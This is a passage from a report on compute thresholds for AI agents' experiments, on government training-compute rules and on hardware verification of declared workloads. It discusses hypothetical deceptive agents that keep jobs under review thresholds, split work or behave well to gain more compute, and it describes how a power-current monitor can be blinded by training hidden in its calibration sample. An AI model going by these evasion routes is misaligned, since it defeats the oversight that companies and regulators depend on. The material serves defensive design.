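With the first set of numbers, *r* / (*p* × *d*) is $25,000. Damage of $20,000 lowers the threshold from 10,000 GPU-hours to 2,000, and damage of $25,000 or more lowers it to zero, so every request needs a review.

Now suppose the company fears a job that would do $1 billion of damage, such as one that helps an agent steal a model. Reviewing every request is worth the cost if more than one request in 4 million is for such a job. Nobody can know whether the rate is that high. If a company has examined 10,000 requests and found none that were harmful, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but no lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 4 million, it would need to examine about 12 million requests and find none. Even then, the record would cover only past models. A new model may behave differently,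 and an agent that intends harm may behave well until it has a good opportunity.

The catch rate is uncertain too. A company can measure how often reviewers notice careless mistakes, but a deceptive agent would try to make its request look ordinary. The cost rule works well for deciding which jobs to check for waste, but for disasters it can lead to reviewing everything or nothing, depending on a guessed probability.

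### A number from reviewers' time

A company has a limited number of reviewers, so it can set the threshold high enough that they can read every request properly. To do this, it needs to know how job sizes vary.

On most clusters, a few large jobs use much of the compute. A simple way to describe this is a Pareto distribution, which has a smallest job size *x* and an exponent that determines how quickly large jobs become rare. With an exponent of 1.2, the share of jobs larger than *T* is (*x*/*T*)^1.2. Those jobs' share of the compute is (*x*/*T*)^0.2, because weighting each job by its size lowers the exponent by one.

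Suppose agents submit a million jobs a week and reviewers can read 500 requests, or one in 2,000. Setting (*x*/*T*)^1.2 equal to 1/2,000 gives a threshold of about 560*x*. If the smallest job takes 1 GPU-hour, agents have to ask permission for jobs above about 560 GPU-hours, and the jobs reviewed account for (1/560)^0.2, or about 28%, of the compute.

| Reviews per week | Threshold, if the smallest job is 1 GPU-hour | Share of compute that reviewers see |
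|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,800 GPU-hours | 19% |
| 500 | 560 GPU-hours | 28% |
| 5,000 | 83 GPU-hours | 41% |

Hiring ten times as many reviewers increases the share of compute they see by only about half, so the first reviews are by far the most valuable. These shares are long-run averages, and with an exponent this close to 1, a few enormous jobs can double or halve them in any given week.

Records from real clusters show that large jobs use a disproportionate share of computing resources, but the size of that share varies a lot. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that jobs with eight or more GPUs made up less than 10% of jobs but used around 60% of the computing resources. The share can be much higher on clusters used to develop language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024)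 reports that jobs with at least 256 GPUs took more than 96% of the GPU time on one such cluster, while single-GPU jobs took less than 2%. On an earlier cluster that ran other kinds of AI work, single-GPU jobs took more than 68%. *SAKURAONE* (2026) also found that small jobs were the most numerous on a language-model cluster, while large ones used most of the GPU time.

If a few large jobs use nearly all of a cluster's compute, a high threshold covers most of that compute with few reviews. If single-GPU jobs dominate, even a low threshold on individual jobs misses most of the compute. A company should therefore base the threshold on its own job records rather than a textbook distribution. The records should be recent, because agents may divide work differently from people.

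Reviewers can also check some jobs below the threshold. If they reserve 50 of their 500 weekly reviews for randomly chosen smaller jobs, the threshold rises from about 560 to 615 GPU-hours, and the share of compute above it falls by only half a percentage point. Over a year, they would review 2,600 random jobs. If 1% were unwanted, they should find about 26, or fewer if they miss some, and the company could use that count to estimate *p* for the cost rule. A sample this small would almost certainly miss a single dangerous job among a million, but an agent that keeps its jobs just under the threshold could no longer be sure of avoiding review.

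The company can also check whether jobs cluster just below the threshold, though clustering doesn't prove evasion. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* found that job lengths clustered at particular values, possibly because users relied on preset time limits. If the company's own template requests 990 GPU-hours, many jobs will be submitted at that size with no intent to evade the threshold.

### The least compute a feared act needs

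For severe harm, a company can base the threshold on how much compute the harm requires instead of guessing how likely it is. The company lists the things it fears an agent might do, estimates the least compute each would take, and sets the threshold below that amount. The table uses the estimates from earlier examples and shows how many reviews each threshold would require, assuming a million jobs a week, the smallest of which uses 1 GPU-hour.

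| What the company fears | GPU-hours needed | Jobs of at least that size |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters | 42 | About 11,000 a week |
| Running 100 unmonitored agents for 88 hours | 180 | About 2,000 a week |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch | 4,100 | About 46 a week |
| A training run of 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | Less than one a year |

With capacity for 500 reviews a week, the company can't set the threshold below 560 GPU-hours. That is low enough to catch the two training runs from scratch, but much too high to catch fine-tuning or the group of agents. The reviewers' time sets a minimum for the threshold, and the compute needed for the act the company fears sets a maximum. When the minimum is above the maximum, no single threshold works, and the company has to narrow down which jobs need approval. For fine-tuning, it could require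 approval for any job, whatever its size, that loads the weights of a model that monitors other agents. Few experiments need those weights, so there should be few jobs to review.

The estimates can be wrong, particularly if an agent finds a method that needs less compute than the ones the company knows about. A company could test its estimates by asking a trusted team to retrain a model to evade the monitors with 40 GPU-hours, then 20, then 10, until the team fails. Even then, the company should set the threshold well below the smallest amount that worked, perhaps at a tenth of it. The threshold should apply to cumulative use, so that an agent cannot avoid it by splitting the retraining into several small jobs.

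### Counting actions instead of compute

Some researchers doubt that compute is the right thing to limit. In the position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes that regulators limit how long an agent can act on its own. Osogami argues that designers can remove obviously dangerous actions from an agent's options, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of harmless-looking actions is harmless as a whole.

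In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk. After *T* actions, it has to involve a person. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not each token the agent writes. If several agents work together, their actions count toward the same limit. A developer would give the regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for that limit.

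Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. But agents gain much of their reasoning ability from the compute they use while running, which is harder to regulate. Researchers know less about how ability grows with this compute, several parties can run the same agent in parallel, and it is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins. An agent can also learn from a long search and afterwards get the same result in a single step that uses little compute.

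Some of these objections are weaker inside a company. A scheduler can add up all the compute used on a task, so the company doesn't have to decide where one run ends or whether it was training. The objection about learning is harder to answer, because an agent that has already worked out a harmful plan may need very little compute to carry it out.

Action counts have the opposite weakness, because a single action can submit a 5,000 GPU-hour training run. The two limits work better together. For example, an agent might have to ask permission before exceeding 1,000 GPU-hours or 500 outside actions, whichever comes first.

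Going from *T* − 1 actions to *T* is also less safe than it looks, because a thousand small increases add up to a large one and evidence from easy tasks may not apply to harder ones. Osogami presents the proposal as a starting point, and says that length is not a direct measure of risk and that there is no solution yet for agents that collaborate by chance. Osogami also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but if a company doesn't fully trust its agents, it is better to put the counter in a gateway they don't control.

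In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, an opinion piece for companies that run networks and data centres, Tsipursky proposes a broader limit than compute. An "authority budget" is the most delegated power an agent may use without a person's approval. An agent that manages a network might be allowed to read measurements and recommend changes, but need approval to reset passwords, change billing records or spend money. Authority is closer than GPU-hours to what a company cares about, but it has no unit of measurement, so in practice the budget becomes a list of permissions, which can include a compute threshold.

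### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold based on the compute a feared act needs goes out of date as methods improve. Osogami cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that compute thresholds should change with advances in data quality, training methods and model design. The rate of improvement is very uncertain, but suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by three to six each year. Something that takes 1,000 GPU-hours today would then take 167 to 333 in a year and 28 to 111 in two years. Faster chips reduce the GPU-hours further but not the FLOP, which is a good reason to define a safety threshold in FLOP and let software convert it to GPU-hours.

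Meanwhile, the company's cluster grows, which pushes the threshold up because more jobs need review at any given threshold. Suppose that in a year the number of jobs doubles to 2 million a week and every job becomes twice as large. If the company can still review only 500 requests a week, the lowest threshold it can manage rises from 560 to about 2,000 GPU-hours. If it instead lowers the threshold from 1,000 to 333 GPU-hours to keep up with better methods, requests rise from about 250 a week, half of what its reviewers can handle, to about 4,300, more than eight times what they can handle.

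The separate cost and safety limits described earlier would ease this conflict if the safety limit applied only to certain jobs, such as those that save a new model or can access monitoring systems. AI screening can also reduce the number of requests that people read, but it has the weaknesses already discussed.

A company can relax its rules for one type of action without raising the threshold for everything. *PegasusAI Studio* describes a system in which every job submission needs approval, but edits within the user's own workflow and data folders do not. The paper gives resubmitting a job after a repair as an example of something an agent might one day do unattended, if it proves reliable.

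A yearly review is too slow if the compute needed can fall sixfold in that time. It would be better to check the threshold every few months, and whenever the company starts using a new model, buys faster chips or learns of a cheaper training method. The company should write down the reason for each number. Raising a threshold speeds up everyone's work, so some people will want to raise it, and a written reason gives them a specific argument to answer.

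### Spending caps on employees

Many companies already limit how much AI their employees use. Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* (Bloomberg, November 2026) reports that Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 and planned to cut it to as little as $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a cap of $100. The caps cover tokens, and employees who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption.

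Apple's limit allows exemptions, so it is more like an approval requirement than the hard cap described in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, though people, not AI systems, ask for permission. Some employees told Gurman that few of their colleagues had been using the full $300. A cap that few people reach requires few exemptions but also saves little money. It isn't clear how much Apple will save.

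Caps at other companies vary widely. Tesla allows $200 a week. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), Uber set a limit of $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool after using up its AI budget early in the year. An employee with three tools can therefore spend $4,500 a month.

Digiday describes several ways advertising agencies have limited AI use. Roast gives each employee a set number of tokens and raises the limit at busy times. Dept caps teams instead of individuals. PMG sets the limit at $50 a day, and staff who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using different models. Brainlabs avoids hard caps. Employees who use up their allowance show their work to the head of their department, who moves them to the next level if the work is good.

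The Brainlabs arrangement is the most useful model for agents, because the reviewer judges what the agent produced with its last allowance before granting the next. It works less well for safety, since an agent could do excellent work at the lower levels to get more compute.

These caps all control people's spending on tokens, so they aren't evidence about the right threshold for agents' experiments, and the amounts would be far too low for an AI developer. Apple's $200 is a twelfth of what the median OpenAI researcher's agents used per day in October at list prices. The caps do show that companies set limits with exceptions and change them as costs become clearer.

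Much less is public about limits on AI developers' own agents. Pistillo and colleagues draw on system cards, risk reports and safety posts from OpenAI and Anthropic, but cite no published figure for how much compute agents may use without approval. They want companies to report one that covers the combined compute of any agents that can coordinate. Some developers may well have internal thresholds, but outsiders have no number to compare with their own.

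### What agents do with the compute they get

A token cap would miss most of the cost of experiments. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026), a study from Salesforce and Datadog published in November, gives the example of an agent that had to choose among nine optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. The agent's tokens cost about $2, and the GPU time it held cost about $520.

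The ComputeWise benchmark measures how well research agents use GPUs. The agents work on simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs and evaluations. An eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the original results, so the agent can base its next decision on real numbers. Because the results are known in advance, the right answer to each task is known too. The score is the time an agent takes to reach a correct, supported answer, divided by the time a careful schedule would take. Eight of the nine tasks use four GPUs, and the other uses eight.

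Eight models did the tasks without help. Of all the GPU time they held, 52% was used for work necessary to reach the answer, 22% was used for unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. A quarter of the scored runs took at least twice as long as the careful schedule.

In the optimizer task, it was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine candidates could not meet the stated rule. Claude Opus 5.5 still trained all of them to the end, in 50 runs. It got the right answer after 19 hours, when a careful schedule would have taken 4. Its GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so a manager who looked only at utilisation would not have noticed the wasted compute.

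These percentages don't measure how much compute research agents usually waste. Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which waste persisted after simple fixes, and no agent used a real GPU. The careful schedules also relied on information the agents didn't have, such as how long each job would take. People waste compute too. The paper cites a 2019 study of a production cluster, where successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest training loss.

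A company that sets an agent's budget from what similar tasks used in the past may build the waste from those tasks into the allowance. Compute use can also vary a lot for the same work. In the study, three runs of the same model performed the same 16 training jobs on one task, and the fastest held 6.9 GPU-hours while the slowest held 14.7. A budget therefore needs a margin, and a moderate overrun is weak evidence of misconduct.

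Telling agents to use the chips fully is a poor way to reduce wasted compute. When Pakhomov and colleagues asked two Claude models to keep every GPU busy until all the runs were finished, the share of time spent on unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%. Giving the agents a job scheduler instead raised it to 25%. The experiments didn't include a GPU-hour budget, so it is unknown whether a tight budget would make agents choose their experiments more carefully or leave them without an answer.

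A plan made before the first job helped much more. Pakhomov and colleagues built a program that has the agent list the jobs it might need and the early results that would make some of them unnecessary. The program then starts the jobs, stops those no longer needed, and calls the agent only when a result needs judging. It removed about 82% of the extra time across five models. However, it worked better with the Claude models than with OpenAI's, and its developers had adjusted it on the same nine tasks.

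This program would be a cheaper way to reduce waste than human review. In nearly all the Claude comparisons, it freed 1.2 to 57 GPU-hours per run, worth $8 to $394 at the study's price of $6.88 per GPU-hour. Its tokens cost less than $15, while a $150 human review would often cost more than it saved. With the program handling waste, people can concentrate on large jobs and on requests that might be dangerous. The study's higher GPU price does strengthen the case for reviewing large jobs, because it would lower the cost rule's threshold from 10,000 GPU-hours to about 3,600.

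A reviewer can ask which early result would end the experiment. On a task with 49 possible training runs, 24 were enough, but only 27 of 48 plans included a point at which to check whether to stop. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested with the program, never included one. If a request has no such point, the reviewer has good reason to approve only part of the requested compute.

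The study also gives a reason to distrust agents' estimates. On the task with eight GPUs, one evaluation took 8.1 hours, far longer than most of the others. In every plan, the agent underestimated this evaluation relative to its other estimates, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. With errors of that size, a job that an agent estimates at 800 GPU-hours could use from 1,120 to 9,600. The agent would not have to ask permission for that job if the threshold applied to its estimate, so the threshold should apply to the maximum that the scheduler reserves and enforces.

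The agents had no file that stated the evaluation's length, so these look like honest mistakes. The mistakes also concern a single job, and the length of an ordinary training run is easier to calculate in advance. A short trial can replace much of the guessing. On the simulated GPUs, running two examples from each evaluation was enough to rank the evaluations by length, with an overhead of 0.3%. Real jobs run less evenly, but even a rough measurement would reveal an error as large as a factor of 12.

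## Compute thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Governments also attach rules to amounts of compute, mostly to the total used to train a single model. These amounts are far larger than the thresholds a company might set for its agents. A company can pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without anyone's permission.

### Notice, documentation, licence and ban

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a notice rule, the company must tell a government about the run but can start without waiting for a reply. Under a documentation rule, it must write down how it tests the model and manages the risks, and often publish part of this. Under a licensing rule, it must wait until an authority agrees, so this rule is the external counterpart of an approval requirement. A ban works like a hard cap, because no official can approve the run unless the rule changes.

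The AI laws of the EU, California and New York require notice and documentation, but none requires permission before a training run. The United States requires licences to export advanced chips to some countries. These licences cover the sale of the hardware, not what the buyer trains on it.

### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total (official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026). The model's provider, usually the company that developed it and offers it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers.

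The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can know this before training starts. Companies allocate compute before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and to notify it if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they should keep tracking their use in case it grows. The Commission allows the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

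A provider can therefore notify the Commission before the training run begins, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply before starting. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The decision determines how the law classifies the model, and the company may train it either way. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

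These duties have applied since August 2025, and according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. The Commission can therefore keep a trained model off the market, which gives companies a reason to take the duties seriously even though nobody approves the training run.

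### What counts toward the EU total

The Commission counts a provider's fine-tuning toward a model's total compute because it treats everything the provider does to the model after its first large training run as part of the same model's life. Compute used to generate private training text also counts, even if the company discards the text. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Compute used to test the finished model doesn't count.

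Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 42 GPU-hour fine-tuning job described earlier uses about one 55,000th of that, so an outside company could do it without taking on any of these duties.

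The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers leave out compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory experiments that lead to a better training method. This exclusion looks dated now that agents do research. An agent might run the data experiment, read the result and choose the mixture for the next model without any person learning anything, and the guidelines don't make clear whether that compute counts. This could matter because about 1,700 experiments of that size add up to 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects to revise its list of exclusions as technology changes.

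### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't become one.

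A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model at release and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer can start a run of 10^26 FLOP without asking the state for permission.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it uses the same 10^26 threshold. The main practical difference is that developers in New York will have to report safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours. Like California, New York relies on developers to write down their precautions and follow them.

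### The revoked federal order

The United States had a federal compute threshold for less than fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that no known model had passed that threshold by the end of 2024, while around 20 appeared to have passed the EU's.

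The order also covered hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes its reporting duty for clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that peak. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for reporting a model, so the two thresholds fitted together well.

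President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It had required reports, not permission, and no federal law has replaced its thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Permission needed before a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
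| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP for a model, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | Revoked in January 2025 | No |

### Cloud customers and exported chips

A government can also regulate the companies that supply compute. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Under a customer check, sometimes called "know your customer" after the similar rule for banks, the provider has to verify the identity and stated purpose of anyone renting a large amount of compute.

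Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require such checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the order ended a year later. Cloud providers check many customers for commercial reasons, but that is a weaker safeguard than a legal duty with a set threshold.

Ansari describes a version by the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. They wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 70 million GPU-hours, the first warning might come at 7 million. As with the forty sub-agents, a customer could divide the work evenly among ten providers, and each would see only a tenth of it. Training one model across ten providers' data centres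 would be slow and awkward, but ten separate experiments would be easy to divide.

Export controls are stricter because they require permission. In October 2022 and October 2023, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main measure of a chip under these rules is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to restricted destinations, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

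The rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued much broader rules that limited how much computing power many countries could import, then announced in May that it would rescind them. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell chips of roughly the H200's class to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. More powerful chips stayed under the stricter policy.

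Export licences control where chips go but have little effect on how they are used. Ansari points out that export controls rely on the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power through the cloud or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. They can slow a country's progress by making chips scarce and expensive, but they are poorly suited to stopping a particular training run.

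### A ceiling on training and running

Some proposals would go much further than existing law. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to stop the development of AI that matches or exceeds humans in every area. The appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* give an example that limits training a model to 10^27 FLOP and running it to 10^20 FLOP/s.

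Under the plan, the United States government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed the training ceiling. Within about a year, companies have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency can lower the ceiling as training methods improve, or raise it if developers can show that larger systems are safe. Countries that refuse to join lose access to the best chips.

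Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", enforced through the cluster's hardware. The governor would receive data from the chips and requests for further computation, and the cluster would stop computing if permission stopped. A cluster of that size would take about 79 years to reach the training ceiling at 40% utilisation, so the rule applies to operators far too small to break the ban by themselves. That makes it harder to assemble a forbidden run from many small clusters, but it also brings many harmless operators into the system. The appendix doesn't give the grounds on which the governor would refuse permission.

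A separate table in the appendix adds a licence based on ability. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training a model that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Ability is closer to what people fear than a number of operations is, but it is harder to apply in advance, because a developer can estimate compute before training but nobody knows exactly how intelligent the model will be.

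Aguirre's accounting is stricter than the EU's and includes all the computation that could have affected the model, including work by other AI systems that prepared its training data. The biggest difference is in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Aguirre counts the compute that trained the larger model, which the EU guidelines leave out. If a model that took 8 × 10^26 FLOP is distilled into one that takes 3 × 10^26, the second counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and is over the ceiling.

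Aguirre's compute total excludes trial models that people discard. This exception depends on human judgement, so trials that an AI agent discards apparently count. A company that lets agents run its experiments would therefore reach the ceiling sooner than one whose staff choose among the results, which may be what Aguirre intends.

None of the existing thresholds covers running a model, as Aguirre's ceiling does. The ceiling is also very high. If the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project had 100 billion active parameters, as assumed earlier, its 10,000 agents together averaged about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. The ceiling would stop an enormous system from running extremely fast, but it would still allow a group of agents large enough to do a lot of harm.

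*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), proposes a more flexible treaty, under which countries would agree on a compute threshold above which AI development needs close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if it judged the risks unacceptable. A large run could go ahead if the audits went well, whereas Aguirre's ceiling would forbid it until the agency raised the limit.

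Inspectors would have a harder job under the flexible treaty, because they would have to agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk while a company, and perhaps its government, pressed them to say there was none. A fixed ceiling is cruder but easier to defend, because a run is either over it or not. Both approaches depend on countries believing each other's figures.

### Whether training compute measures risk

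All these rules use training compute as a rough indicator of danger. The usual justification is the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with more parameters, data and compute. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that more capable models tend to use more training compute, that developers can calculate the amount before they train or release a model, and that outsiders can check it in principle. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold does not affect small companies.

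Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should get closer attention, such as tests of what it can do, and the results should determine which precautions the developer has to take. They don't claim that a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is twice as dangerous as one trained with 10^26.

Sara Hooker argues against even this limited use in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises her view that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later.

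The example is good, though the parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but its developer trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. A threshold between the two would still have covered Falcon, the weaker model, but not Llama.

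Defenders of thresholds can reply that the two models are a year apart, and that among models built at the same time with similar methods, more compute still usually means more ability. If so, Hooker's evidence is a reason to update thresholds, as she advises, rather than abandon them. She also suggests combining compute with other measures of risk.

Regulators face much the same conflict as a company that updates the compute threshold for its agents. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it, since a threshold that catches nearly every serious developer no longer helps a regulator decide where to look. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues, whose work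 Ansari cites, recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with regular reviews.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the text consolidated in July still had 10^25. The threshold is a rough filter, and the EU rules partly make up for this by letting the Commission add smaller models and hear arguments for removing larger ones. This approach is sensible, provided the Commission has enough staff to examine the exceptions.

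### Ways around a training threshold

A developer can sometimes get more ability out of a model without passing a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to do this, with estimates of how much compute each can save:

| Method | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | A performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
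| Reuse | Trains a new model with help from an older one, as in distillation | Up to ten times less training compute |
| Expansion | Adds parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% less training compute |
| Heavier inference | Lets the model do more work on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer |

With reuse, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP might need only 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that actual savings could be larger or smaller, because their figures come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes.

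Regulators have since partly closed these gaps. California counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, while the federal order left unclear whether it counted. The EU guidelines count fine-tuning too, along with the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, which should cover most cases of expansion. Distillation remains a gap in the EU because the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The provider must count the compute used to generate the larger model's answers if those answers aren't public, but this is usually small compared with the compute used to train that model.

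Using more compute at inference is harder to deal with, because it needs no extra training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They recommend taking inference into account when applying a threshold.

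The number of answers a developer needs determines whether this is a practical way around the law. Suppose an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens and takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters. If a company trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and then uses 1,000 times more compute per answer, each answer takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The training compute it saves is enough for about 500 million answers. A popular chatbot could produce that many quickly, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. For a company that wants a few million very good answers, such as solutions to research problems, a smaller model that uses more compute per answer would take much less total compute.

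Ansari considers training thresholds a useful first screen, but not enough alone. He surveys twenty ways to govern inference, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. However, none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

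The largest developers train models that exceed the training thresholds anyway, so they have duties for those models. The gap is more serious for a company that downloads someone else's model and runs it on 50,000 chips. That company may have no duties under a training threshold, even though it could be running one of the largest groups of agents in the world.

### Checking compute from outside

Existing thresholds depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. Ansari finds no independent technical check of these figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Self-reporting may be good enough for a law backed by fines and access to company records, but rival states under a treaty would want more verification.

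The simplest check is to count chips. A site with 10,000 H100s can do at most 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day at 16-bit precision, so it would need more than three years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. An inspector could rule out a forbidden run there without knowing what the chips did. A site with a million chips could reach the ceiling in under two weeks, so the inspector would have to know whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

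Chips could report their own compute use. H100 chips already contain counters for operations and memory use, but the chip's owner can access these through its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, so tamper-resistant meters would be more trustworthy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to spread them widely enough.

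An alternative is to measure a chip from outside, where its owner's software can't interfere. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours while it ran different kinds of work. In the hypothetical scenario he tested, the operator had declared three permitted activities (reading prompts, generating text and idling), and training was prohibited.

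Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of the permitted work, with no examples of training, and had it flag anything that looked different. He then tried to hide training in five ways, such as alternating it with text generation, running both at once, or changing the timing of its steps. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of text generation, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

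This approach has an advantage over a classifier that learns to recognize training, because an inspector who knows exactly what the operator has declared doesn't have to foresee every way of disguising it. Earlier classifiers identified 97% to 98% of ordinary cases, but one caught only 43% of training disguised by a method it hadn't learned.

However, the inspector needs recordings that contain only the declared work, and Kimpson found that bad recordings can make the check useless. The model scores each stretch of current by how unusual it looks, and an alarm threshold is set so that about 5% of a separate sample of permitted work scores above it. If an operator secretly trains during the recording of that sample, the high scores push the threshold up. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 in the sample made the model miss every stretch of training in one hidden run. It raised no extra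 alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no sign of a problem.

This failure can happen without cheating. When Kimpson fitted the model only to text generation but included idle time in the sample that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. Testing this monitor on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged almost none of that training. The same test didn't expose the fault in the monitor with the 18 added stretches, which caught more than 99% of openly run training but missed the hidden run. Inspectors would need to watch the recordings being made and test the monitor on training disguised as carefully as a cheating operator would disguise it.

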